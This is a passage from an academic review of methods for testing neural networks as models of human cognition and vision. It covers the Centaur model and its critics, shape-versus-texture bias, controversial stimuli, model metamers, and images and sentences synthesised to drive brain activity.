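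This link assumes that distance in the model has a psychological meaning, and the result can depend on the researcher's choice of layer and distance measure. It can also depend on whether the researcher represents a category such as "bird" by the activations for the word or by the average activations for many birds. Companies often do not release the activations of their commercial models, which rules out the method for those models.

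Prompting is more direct. Researchers give the model the same instructions that people receive and record its answer, repeating the question if they need a distribution of answers. This assumes that the answer reflects the ability being tested rather than the wording of the question or a tendency to answer in a certain way. Models also sometimes write an explanation instead of giving one of the permitted answers.

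A language model's answers to prompts can disagree with the probabilities it assigns to sentences. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues prompted models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and found low accuracy and a bias towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in 2024 that the models' probabilities agreed with human judgements on key constructions. Both results are possible because a model can answer "yes" to "the keys is on the table" and still give that sentence a lower probability than "the keys are on the table". Answering the question requires understanding what "grammatical" means as well as knowing the grammar, and Hu and Frank found that such extra demands hide the abilities of smaller models in particular. Probabilities are probably the better measure for testing a hypothesis about knowledge of grammar, but wrong answers to prompts are relevant to a hypothesis about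 how people make explicit judgements.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the third link assumes that they write more on the puzzles that take people longer. The evidence that Shah and colleagues cite is mixed. De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues concluded in 2025 that thinking takes similar effort in large reasoning models and people, but Yueqing Hu asked in 2026 whether the text might instead be "performative scaffolding". Other researchers have found information about the answer in a model's activations before it writes any reasoning. In those cases the text may partly justify an answer the model has already reached, and its length would not measure the work of reaching it. Formatting instructions can also change the text's length without making the problem harder.

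Even a strong correlation between length and response time might show only that some problems need more steps than others for any solver. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes longer than adding two single digits for almost any system that works digit by digit. A more informative test would use problems that need the same number of steps but differ in how hard people find them.

The third stage, measuring the fit, can mislead if it relies on averages. Suppose people solve 95 percent of one-rule puzzles and 65 percent of two-rule puzzles. A model that solves 80 percent of each matches their average exactly, but it shows no effect of adding a rule, which is what the experiment was designed to measure.

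### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied one linking hypothesis to 160 widely varied psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices in total. They transcribed the experiments into ordinary language to make a dataset called Psych-101, in which each transcript contains the instructions followed by everything one participant saw and did. They then trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur. The linking hypothesis is that the probability Centaur gives to a response, given the transcript so far, is the probability that the participant will make it.

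The training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W holds the original weights, α sets the size of the correction, and L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices that training adjusts. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain only 128,000, because their shared dimension is 8. The training loss counted only the participants' responses, so Centaur did not learn to predict the instructions.

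Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in Psych-101 and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over responses, where p is the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual response. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

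| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive models are established theories of particular tasks, written as equations. Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than these models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 means it typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the response a person made, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models.

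The comparison favours Centaur somewhat. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but here the cognitive model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could learn a person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript. The cognitive model tested on the three-option task had been fitted to a task with two options, and its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing.

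Binz and colleagues also linked Centaur to response times through Hick's law, which says that choices take longer as the entropy of the possible responses, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, increases. Two equally likely responses have an entropy of 1 bit, and responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.47 bits, so the second choice should be faster. Regressions on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87 percent of the variance in nearly 4 million log-transformed response times, compared with 75 percent for Llama and 77 percent for the cognitive models. These figures include variance explained by random effects, which typically capture differences such as some people being slower overall, so entropy alone explains less.

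The claimed link to the brain is based on two fMRI datasets. In the first, 94 people each made 300 choices in a learning task. A regression from Centaur's activations predicted the average activity in each brain region, in a separate scanning block, better than one from Llama's activations at every layer. This is reasonable evidence that training on choices added information that is also present in the brain during such choices. It is weak evidence about whether Centaur makes choices the way people do, since any model that predicts a choice well should contain information related to the choice. The activations of a conventional cognitive model predicted brain activity much less well, but such a model has only a few variables that the regression can use.

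In the second dataset, five people read 1,000 sentences. Training on choices improved the correlation with the language network by only 0.007 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the improvement was not significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues state a modest aim for this test, which is to show that the match to the brain remains after the training.

### Removing the task

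People's successive choices are related, and a model can use this to predict them without any information about the task. Suppose a participant choosing between two options repeats the previous choice 80 percent of the time. A model that uses only this fact has an average negative log-likelihood of −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50, well below the 0.69 for guessing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such dependencies. They found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when its input left out the psychological task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when its input left out the history of choices.

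Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made more drastic changes to the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one condition they deleted the instructions. In another they deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving a string of letters such as J and I. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, whatever else the text contained.

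Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with misleading instructions. It still beat them on two tasks when given only the sequence of choices. All the changes made its predictions significantly worse, so it also uses text other than the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

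The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, and a transcript in which someone keeps pressing other keys is good evidence that the person is not following the instruction. A human observer asked to predict the next key would soon ignore the instruction too. Deleting the instructions also leaves much information in place, since the remaining text of one task states how many points a different choice would have earned. The condition with only the choices is more damaging, because if a model can beat the cognitive models without any information about the task, then beating them is not evidence that it has captured how people do the task.

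Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study. Burr pointed out that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still does best with the full text, but he thought they had done "enough to shift the burden of proof". Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

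Their original paper contains a partial answer, since Centaur also predicted behaviour in experiments it had not trained on. But a habit such as repeating the last choice carries over from one learning task to another, so success on a new learning task does not rule out the shortcut. The logical reasoning test is more convincing because the answer to one problem should reveal less about the answer to the next, but no cognitive model was available for comparison there. Another possible defence is that Centaur needs familiar prompts. Marcel Binz's project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* recommends describing experiments in terms of button presses, as most of the training data do. Unfamiliar prompts might explain odd behaviour after an unusual instruction, but not good predictions when the prompt omits the task.

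### Making choices without a person to follow

A model that predicts each choice from a person's earlier ones may behave quite differently when it has to continue from its own choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reversal task, in which one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swap after 50 trials. If someone chooses the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times, a model that always predicts a repeat is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it would never switch if it were making the choices itself.

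They generated data for this task from a standard learning model, in which the value V of the chosen option changes after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the value to 0.75, and no reward lowers it to 0.25. The model usually chooses the option with the higher value, so its choices gradually reverse after the swap. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama. But when both models played the task themselves, Centaur reversed less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Because the data came from a known model rather than from people, this part of the study shows that a model can predict choices well without reproducing the process that generated them. It does not directly show how much Centaur differs from a human player.

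The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model but did not show this effect when it made its own choices. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and have to notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by failing to keep to the current one.

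The horizon result conflicts with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the horizon task. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and the two were equivalent in a test with a margin of 3 points. The paper also reported that Centaur and people did a similar amount of exploration aimed at reducing uncertainty. The two studies may differ partly because they measured different things, since total rewards can be similar even when behavior differs from trial to trial. The disagreement about exploration is harder to explain this way and remains unresolved.

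Centaur also exceeds some basic human limits. Critics found that it recalls more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times, O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science*. Jeffrey Bowers's group ran tests of this kind, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The digit result is unsurprising, because a language model can access the exact text of its prompt, and nothing in its design limits it to the seven or so digits people typically remember. More training data might teach Centaur to stop at seven, but it would then imitate the limit without having whatever causes it in people.

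### What a good predictor is for

Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that even a version of Centaur that behaved like a person under such tests would give no clear theoretical insight. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that the same method could model almost any behaviour, including non-human behaviour, and so proposes no cognitive mechanism. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games much better than those of an artificial agent (64 percent correct against 35). But this shows only what Centaur learned from its human data, and training on the agent's moves might well have produced the opposite result. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces the dispute to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The paper argues that Centaur's creators assume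 this view without defending it.

A case study in the original paper best answers the complaint about insight. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into equations and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the equations did not. In those cases, people had followed a reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies improved the fit from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

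Here, Centaur showed which choices were predictable, and the explanation is the weighted average, which anyone can read and test. This use doesn't require Centaur's layers to correspond to anything in a mind. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, also used patterns inside language models to suggest changes to classical models of decision-making, and reported that the revised models predicted held-out choices better. The test is again whether the revised equations fit people's choices, so a suggestion can be useful even if the language model works quite differently from a mind.

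### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers who want to know which model is most like people usually compare how well several models fit. In *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* (2021), Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths report that vision networks match human judgements of similarity and category best when a cognitive model can transform the networks' features. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan tested whether the right model still fits best when such transformations are allowed.

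They used a collection of 4.7 million human judgements in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. The photographs came from a set of 1,854 objects. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a matrix W that remixes the network's features X, and calculated the similarity of every pair of images as S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ. The network's probability of choosing image a from the images a, b and c is

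p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

where T sets how random the choices are. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 3, each has a similarity of 1 to a car, and T is 1, the car is the odd one out with a probability of 0.79. With the most flexible W, several networks predicted people nearly as well as the noise in the judgements allows, and no single network was significantly better than all the rest.

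Avitan and Golan then used each fitted network in place of the human participants to generate artificial choices, setting T so that these choices were as variable as people's. They fitted all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the choices, to these data from scratch and tested them on new images. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size and measured how often the generating network ranked first. Picking a winner at random would be right 5 percent of the time.

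The source won less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand judgements and less than half the time with 100,000. Its success rate levelled off below 80 percent, even with 4.2 million judgements, and near 70 percent with 30 candidates instead of 20. Identifying only the source's type of training objective or architecture was hardly more reliable. In the larger set, the winner matched the source's type of training objective in only 73.7 percent of simulations and its architecture type (convolutional network or transformer) in 70.3 percent. Han and colleagues' earlier recovery tests used activations without noise, so they could not show how often realistic variability leads to the wrong choice.

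More data make the estimate of W more precise, but W can still make different networks alike. Suppose one network has two features, size and whether something is alive, and a second network has the sum and the difference of those features. A matrix can turn either pair into the other, so researchers could not distinguish the two networks with any number of judgements. Real networks do not overlap so completely, but fitting moved all 20 towards the same human-like arrangement of images and removed some of the differences between them.

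The networks that had to change most to fit people were also the hardest to recover. This is likely because, when such a network is the source, it has to relearn a large transformation from noisy choices, and the fitting procedure penalises large departures from the original features. Another network that started closer to the human arrangement has less to learn and can predict choices about new images better. A version of CLIP repeatedly predicted best when it was not the source. Sources whose fitted features varied along many dimensions were also harder to identify. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not improve recovery, so the number of weights was not the main problem.

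Restricting W made the source easier to identify but lowered the accuracy with which the networks predicted people. Choosing the most accurate method may therefore mean choosing the one least able to tell the candidates apart. The exact rates apply only to this task and these networks, and data from neurons might give different results. Avitan and Golan suggest limiting the mapping more tightly. They also suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree, because the networks often all give the same answer to random triplets.

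## Experiments with stimuli built to separate models from people

Avitan and Golan suggested testing networks on images the networks disagree about, because the features of objects in photographs vary together. A strawberry is red, dotted with seeds and roughly heart-shaped, so a network can name it correctly from any one of these features. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture. This cue would work because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network's answers to new photographs of the same kind would match people's, although people do not use that cue.

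Collecting more photographs is a slow way to find out which of two networks is more like people. If the networks agree on 98 percent of photographs, an experiment with 1,000 of them contains about 20 that can be used to distinguish the networks. The alternative is to build images in which features that usually occur together in photographs vary independently.

### The case against benchmarks

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument for such experiments. It distinguishes controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of the images and measures the effect, from prediction-based experiments, in which a model gets a single score across images that differ in many ways. Brain-Score is prediction-based even when its data come from controlled experiments. One of its behavioural datasets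 includes 17 image manipulations, such as reducing photographs to their edges, but the benchmark averages over them. On the edge images, agreement between the errors of the ten leading networks and those of people was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Bowers and colleagues argue that a high score may therefore come from a confound, as in the experiments with added pixels described earlier. They also say that networks account for almost no findings from psychology. Three of their examples concern shape and arrangement:

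- Global shape. Baker and colleagues gave networks silhouettes of objects. Making the outline jagged, which destroys local shape but keeps the overall form, hurt the networks more than rearranging the parts did. People show the opposite pattern.
- Relations between parts. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to identify figures made of connected lines. People rarely mistook a figure for the original if one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, but often did if two lines had moved without changing such relations. Networks confused both kinds of figure with the original, even after training on the relations.
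- Uncrowding. People find it harder to see which way two vertical lines are offset when a square surrounds them, but adding more squares alongside makes the task easier again. Standard networks do not reproduce this.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer replies that the journal published from other researchers. DiCarlo and colleagues object that the critics offer no better model. Summerfield and Thompson argue that psychological models each explain a narrow set of results, so that a model of crowding typically does not explain how the visual system fills in missing parts of a scene. Several commentators consider it a minimum requirement that a model accept photographs as input, which psychological models usually cannot do. Wichmann and colleagues see no evidence that future networks could not overcome at least some of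 the failures. Golan and 14 co-authors defend a mixture of methods. They argue that controlled experiments address precise questions but depend on the theorist's assumptions and may miss what makes real scenes hard to interpret, while natural images allow broad comparisons but may not settle which mechanism is right.

Bowers and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning networks, and that improving them was the first of four approaches they had recommended. They regard the ability to process photographs as a bonus, and point out that current networks explain neither crowding nor filling-in. They also accept that networks have had some successes, such as when networks trained without labels reproduced people's mistakes about how glossy a surface is.

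The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. DiCarlo and colleagues announced that Brain-Score would add a controlled experiment on the arrangement of object parts, and Bowers's group is building MindSet, its own public collection of such tests. They still disagree about scoring, because Bowers and colleagues want to know whether a manipulation affects a model as it affects people, and averaging over conditions hides this. The critics have the stronger argument about confounds. A model that cannot process photographs has a real limitation, but its failure is not evidence that a network that can process them does so as people do.

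### Shape against texture

The most widely used controlled test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks), by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images, in 16 categories, from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers gave networks the same images and used a fixed rule to convert the networks' 1,000 output categories into the same 16.

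The linking hypothesis is that a network's chosen category corresponds to a person's because both depend on the same cue. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and leaves out answers that match neither. People scored 96 percent. Four standard networks scored between 17 and 43 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues then retrained one of them, ResNet-50, on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 percent. The original failure was therefore evidence against that network as trained, not against its architecture.

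Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, from 2023 and 2024. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25. The early images were blurred and nearly colourless and lacked faint contrasts, and these limits gradually eased during training.

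| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% |
| ResNet-50, another set of photographs | 34% |
| ResNet-50, the same set with the developmental schedule | 70 to 90% |
| CLIP, a large version | about 60% |
| Vision-language models answering questions | 53 to 74% |
| People | 96% |

The range for the developmental schedule reflects a trade-off with accuracy at naming objects. The version that scored 70 percent was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, while a version that scored 83 percent was about four percentage points less accurate. Removing faint contrasts had the largest effect. In a smaller experiment, it raised shape bias from 34 to 73 percent by itself, whereas blur alone raised it only to 41 percent.

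Gavrikov and colleagues also found that rewording the question could shift one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent with little change in accuracy. The model's weights and the images stayed the same, so a low score can result from how the researcher obtains the answer. Their analysis suggests that the model's image-processing part retains both shape and texture cues, and that the language part tends to suppress one of them.

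### What the shape score measures

Problems with the images make the original contrast less clear. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that adds up evidence across the whole picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raises networks' scores as much as training on repainted photographs does.

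Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. A model that gives the shape answer on 8 percent of images and the texture answer on 2 percent has the same shape bias as one that gives them on 80 and 20 percent. When ImageNet networks could choose from all 1,000 categories, they gave the shape answer 4 percent of the time and the texture answer 21 percent. In the paper's study of 88 people, agreement was fairly high about the shapes (0.73, where 1 is perfect) but only 0.29 about the textures. People may therefore favour shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

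Burgert and colleagues tried removing one cue at a time. They showed 20 people and a range of networks photographs with the texture smoothed away or with the image cut into squares and shuffled. The table gives the share of normal accuracy that remained:

| Change to the image | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% | – | – |
| 3 × 3 squares shuffled | 83% | – | – |
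| 6 × 6 squares shuffled | 28% | 62% | 76% |

They conclude that older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. This is compatible with Geirhos and colleagues' result because the experiments measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that putting cues in conflict shows which one dominates, while removing a cue shows how much recognition normally depends on it. A network could follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still lose little accuracy when texture is removed.

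Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining difference comes from architecture or training. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that it comes from convolution, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and that more data will not remove it. Kayyam trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so the networks could use either shape or texture. When the two cues conflicted in later tests, the networks classified by texture. But the networks without convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which weakens the argument that convolution is specifically responsible. Lu and colleagues' results also show that a convolutional network can score close to people on the standard test.

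A high score for preferring shape also does not show that a network learns as people do. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Malhotra and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained to favour shape, froze 49 of its 50 layers, and taught it new objects that differed both in shape and in another feature, such as the position of a coloured patch. The network learned the other feature, whereas people learned the shape and could not learn some of the other features at all. The frozen layers must still have carried the non-shape information, so the earlier training had changed which cue the network used to classify familiar categories without making it learn new ones as people do.

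Results from other shape tests also call for caution. Lu and colleagues used pictures of scenes whose elements form a large hidden shape, which people recognise easily. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named the shape in 14 percent of the pictures, not much more than the 9 percent after ordinary training. The developmental schedule raised this to 36 percent, compared with 15 percent for ChatGPT-4o and 21 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *BareBones* (2026) reports that the performance of 26 vision-language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, collapsed on silhouettes. However, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent transformers it tested, including DINOv3, contain enough shape information to separate an object from its background even when the textures are random. Networks can therefore have shape information without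 using it to name objects.

### Images that make two models disagree

Cue-conflict images test a difference that somebody has already thought of. Golan and colleagues let the models determine the images instead. To separate model A from model B, they search for an image that A confidently calls a 7 and B confidently calls a 3. The score they maximise is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

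where p_A(7) is the probability model A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.85 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, so c is 0.85. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction raises c. An image counts as controversial if c reaches 0.75. People cannot agree with both models about such an image, so their answers are bound to count against at least one of them.

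Golan and colleagues' linking hypothesis is that a model's probability for each category corresponds to a person's judgement of how likely that category is to be present. They adjusted the models' confidence using labelled images, not human responses, so flexible fitting could not make the models look alike.

Their first experiment compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, and 100 ordinary digits. The second compared seven models that recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. In two rounds with 30 people each, participants rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones.

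Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they learn only to assign labels. Images on which two ordinary discriminative models disagreed usually looked meaningless to people. The digit model that best predicted people's ratings was generative. It learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a new image by how well its representation of each digit accounts for that image. In the second experiment, the best model was a hybrid trained both to assign labels and to estimate how probable an image is.

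Further comparisons help to identify which features of the models explain their failures. The hybrid did better than a discriminative network with the same architecture, so architecture does not explain the difference between them. The difference could come from the training objective or from an extra procedure that refined each image before the hybrid classified it. In the digit experiment, the best model also used a separate network for each digit, but giving a discriminative model the same structure did not help. Adding pictures without digits to a discriminative model's training did not help either, because the model still detected digits in images that people found unrecognisable.

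Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may have a generative component, and the evidence for this is moderate. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did, and some discriminative models predicted responses to the ordinary images better than the winning models. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than networks trained to resist adversarial images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) adds some support from cue-conflict images, which generative models classify by shape much more often than conventional networks do.

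The method also works for language. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes pairs of sentences for which two language models disagree about which sentence is more probable. People then judge which sentence they would be more likely to encounter. As with surprisal, the linking hypothesis is that a model's probabilities correspond to people's expectations, but here it applies to whole sentences and explicit judgements. The researchers could produce such pairs for all common types of language model. The pairs separated models that had otherwise seemed to predict people's judgements equally well, so the earlier ties were at least partly due to the choice of sentences.

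### Images that a layer treats as the same

Controversial images test a model's answers, whereas Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) test its internal layers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adapt the idea of metamers, which are lights that differ physically but look the same. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image, although its pixels may be very different. For example, if a layer recorded only average brightness, any two equally bright pictures would be metamers for it.

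To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues start with noise and change the pixels until a chosen layer's activations match those for, say, a photograph of a dog. In a network without feedback, all later layers then match too, so the network still classifies the image as a dog. The linking hypothesis is that the layer discards only information that people's object recognition also discards. If so, people should also see a dog. Unlike Brindley's principle, this hypothesis does not require the two images to look identical, because people may notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising objects.

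They tested ten vision networks. Five were trained on ImageNet and ranked between 1st and 59th on a benchmark of brain prediction, and five were trained on larger datasets. In two experiments, 22 and 21 people assigned natural images and metamers to one of 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were generally easy to recognise. For the last layers, accuracy fell almost to chance, about 6 percent, and many of the images looked like noise. Twenty people who listened to metamers from two speech-recognition networks had the same difficulty with late layers.

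The metamers' activations usually correlated at close to 1 with those of the originals, and people did no better where the match was closer, so poor matching does not explain the result. Networks trained without labels also produced metamers that people struggled to recognise, so training on labels cannot be the only cause. Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but in every network, metamers from late layers remained much harder than natural images. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network therefore seems to discard information in its own way, beyond what the task requires.

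This failure is harder to attribute to the mapping function than a low shape bias is. If a layer responds identically to a photograph and its metamer, every regression from that layer must predict identical brain responses to both. But IT activity predicts how people categorise images, so IT presumably responds differently to a recognisable dog and to a metamer that looks like noise. Changing the regression weights could not correct the prediction. In practice, the layer's activations match only approximately, so a very sensitive mapping might still separate the two images. Feather and colleagues tested behaviour and did not record brain responses, so the difference in IT responses is an inference.

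Late layers may still have the features found in inferior temporal cortex despite this result, because a layer can represent the right features for photographs and also respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. But a network with such a layer can still rank first on a brain-prediction benchmark, and some of the changes that made metamers more recognisable did not improve brain prediction.

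### Whether unusual images are a fair test

A defender of networks can object that no one claimed a correspondence for images like these. The networks learned from photographs, and the claims about V4 and IT rest mostly on pictures of objects. Geirhos and colleagues recognised a similar problem when their networks did badly on silhouettes and outlines. The unfamiliar style of those pictures might have been the reason, so they designed the cue-conflict images partly to avoid this problem.

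Golan and colleagues reply that unfamiliar images are the most informative. A model with enough parameters can learn to match people on the kind of image it was trained on, whatever its mechanism. Its responses to other images depend on the assumptions it uses to generalise, and a model of human vision should share those assumptions with people.

Whether a failure on synthetic stimuli counts against a model depends on the claim being tested. If a researcher claims only that a layer predicts IT responses to photographs of objects, a failure on noise-like metamers does not contradict the claim. The same failure does count against a claim that the network and the brain recognise objects by the same mechanism, because a mechanism determines the response to any image. A researcher who responds to every failure by narrowing the range of images the claim covers is therefore no longer claiming a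 shared mechanism.

The objection is also weaker for some images than for others. Adults name line drawings as quickly as colour photographs, and infants can recognise line drawings the first time they see them, so a model of human recognition should handle drawings without special training. Noise-like images are further than drawings from anything the visual system evolved to interpret. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 images that fall between these extremes, showing three-dimensional objects with substituted textures from many angles. These images include shading and internal contours, which silhouettes lack, but networks still depended more on texture than people did.

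Researchers can sometimes avoid the objection by searching for controversial examples among natural stimuli. The study of sentences, for example, selected some of its pairs from existing text. Researchers give up some control over what varies when they use natural examples, but if a model's judgments of ordinary sentences differ from people's, the model has failed within the range its defenders claimed.

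## Interventions on brains, stimuli and models

Controversial images and metamers test a network against what people report. Researchers can also test a network against neurons, by using it to design an image or sentence that should push brain activity to a chosen level and then recording whether it does. Both methods test how far a model's predictions extend. Other researchers test causes and effects inside the brain by stimulating or silencing a patch of cortex and checking whether a matching change in the network predicts the effect on behaviour. Still others change only the network, disabling some of its units or retraining it, to test causes and effects inside it.

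### Images that drive V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, designed images for area V4 of two monkeys. They recorded how 75 sites responded to 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds, and fitted an encoding model from the third convolutional layer of AlexNet. To make an image for a site, they started from random noise and changed the pixels in 700 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the site's predicted response. They made five images per site, each from different noise, and showed them to the monkeys on a later day.

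Of the 62 sites that gave reliable recordings, 41 responded more strongly to at least one of the five images than to any of the 640 originals. If anything, noise worked against this result, because a set of 640 images is more likely than a set of five to include an unusually high response by chance. Images made for the same site looked alike but differed from those made for other sites, even sites that responded to overlapping parts of the visual field. The method had therefore not just found images that excite all of V4.

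Bashivan and colleagues also tried to drive one site while holding all the others at baseline, which was harder. The search found no suitable image for 21 of the 62 sites, and only 19 sites exceeded their earlier maximum. Activity at the other sites was generally lower than with the single-site images, but control was only partial.

The full study appeared in *Science* in 2019. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that neurons were on average about 40 percent more active for the synthetic images than for natural ones, but that the model's predictions were only about 54 percent accurate for synthetic images, compared with nearly 90 percent for natural images. If the model and V4 computed the same thing, accuracy should not have dropped so much for synthetic images.

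### Sentences that raise or lower activity

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe et al., 2024) applied the same idea to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. For each sentence, Tuckute and colleagues averaged the response across the left-hemisphere language network, then fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from the activations in layer 22 of GPT2-XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

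They then ran about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts through the model and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the originals, the response was 85.7 percent higher for the sentences chosen to raise activity and 97.5 percent lower for those chosen to reduce it. Four more people read the sentences grouped by type. The differences were in the same directions but smaller, at 12.9 and 56.6 percent.

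The sentence length and position effects that inflated earlier brain scores can't explain this result, because every sentence had six words and people read them in random order. The pattern also did not appear throughout the brain, so a general effect such as alertness is a less likely explanation.

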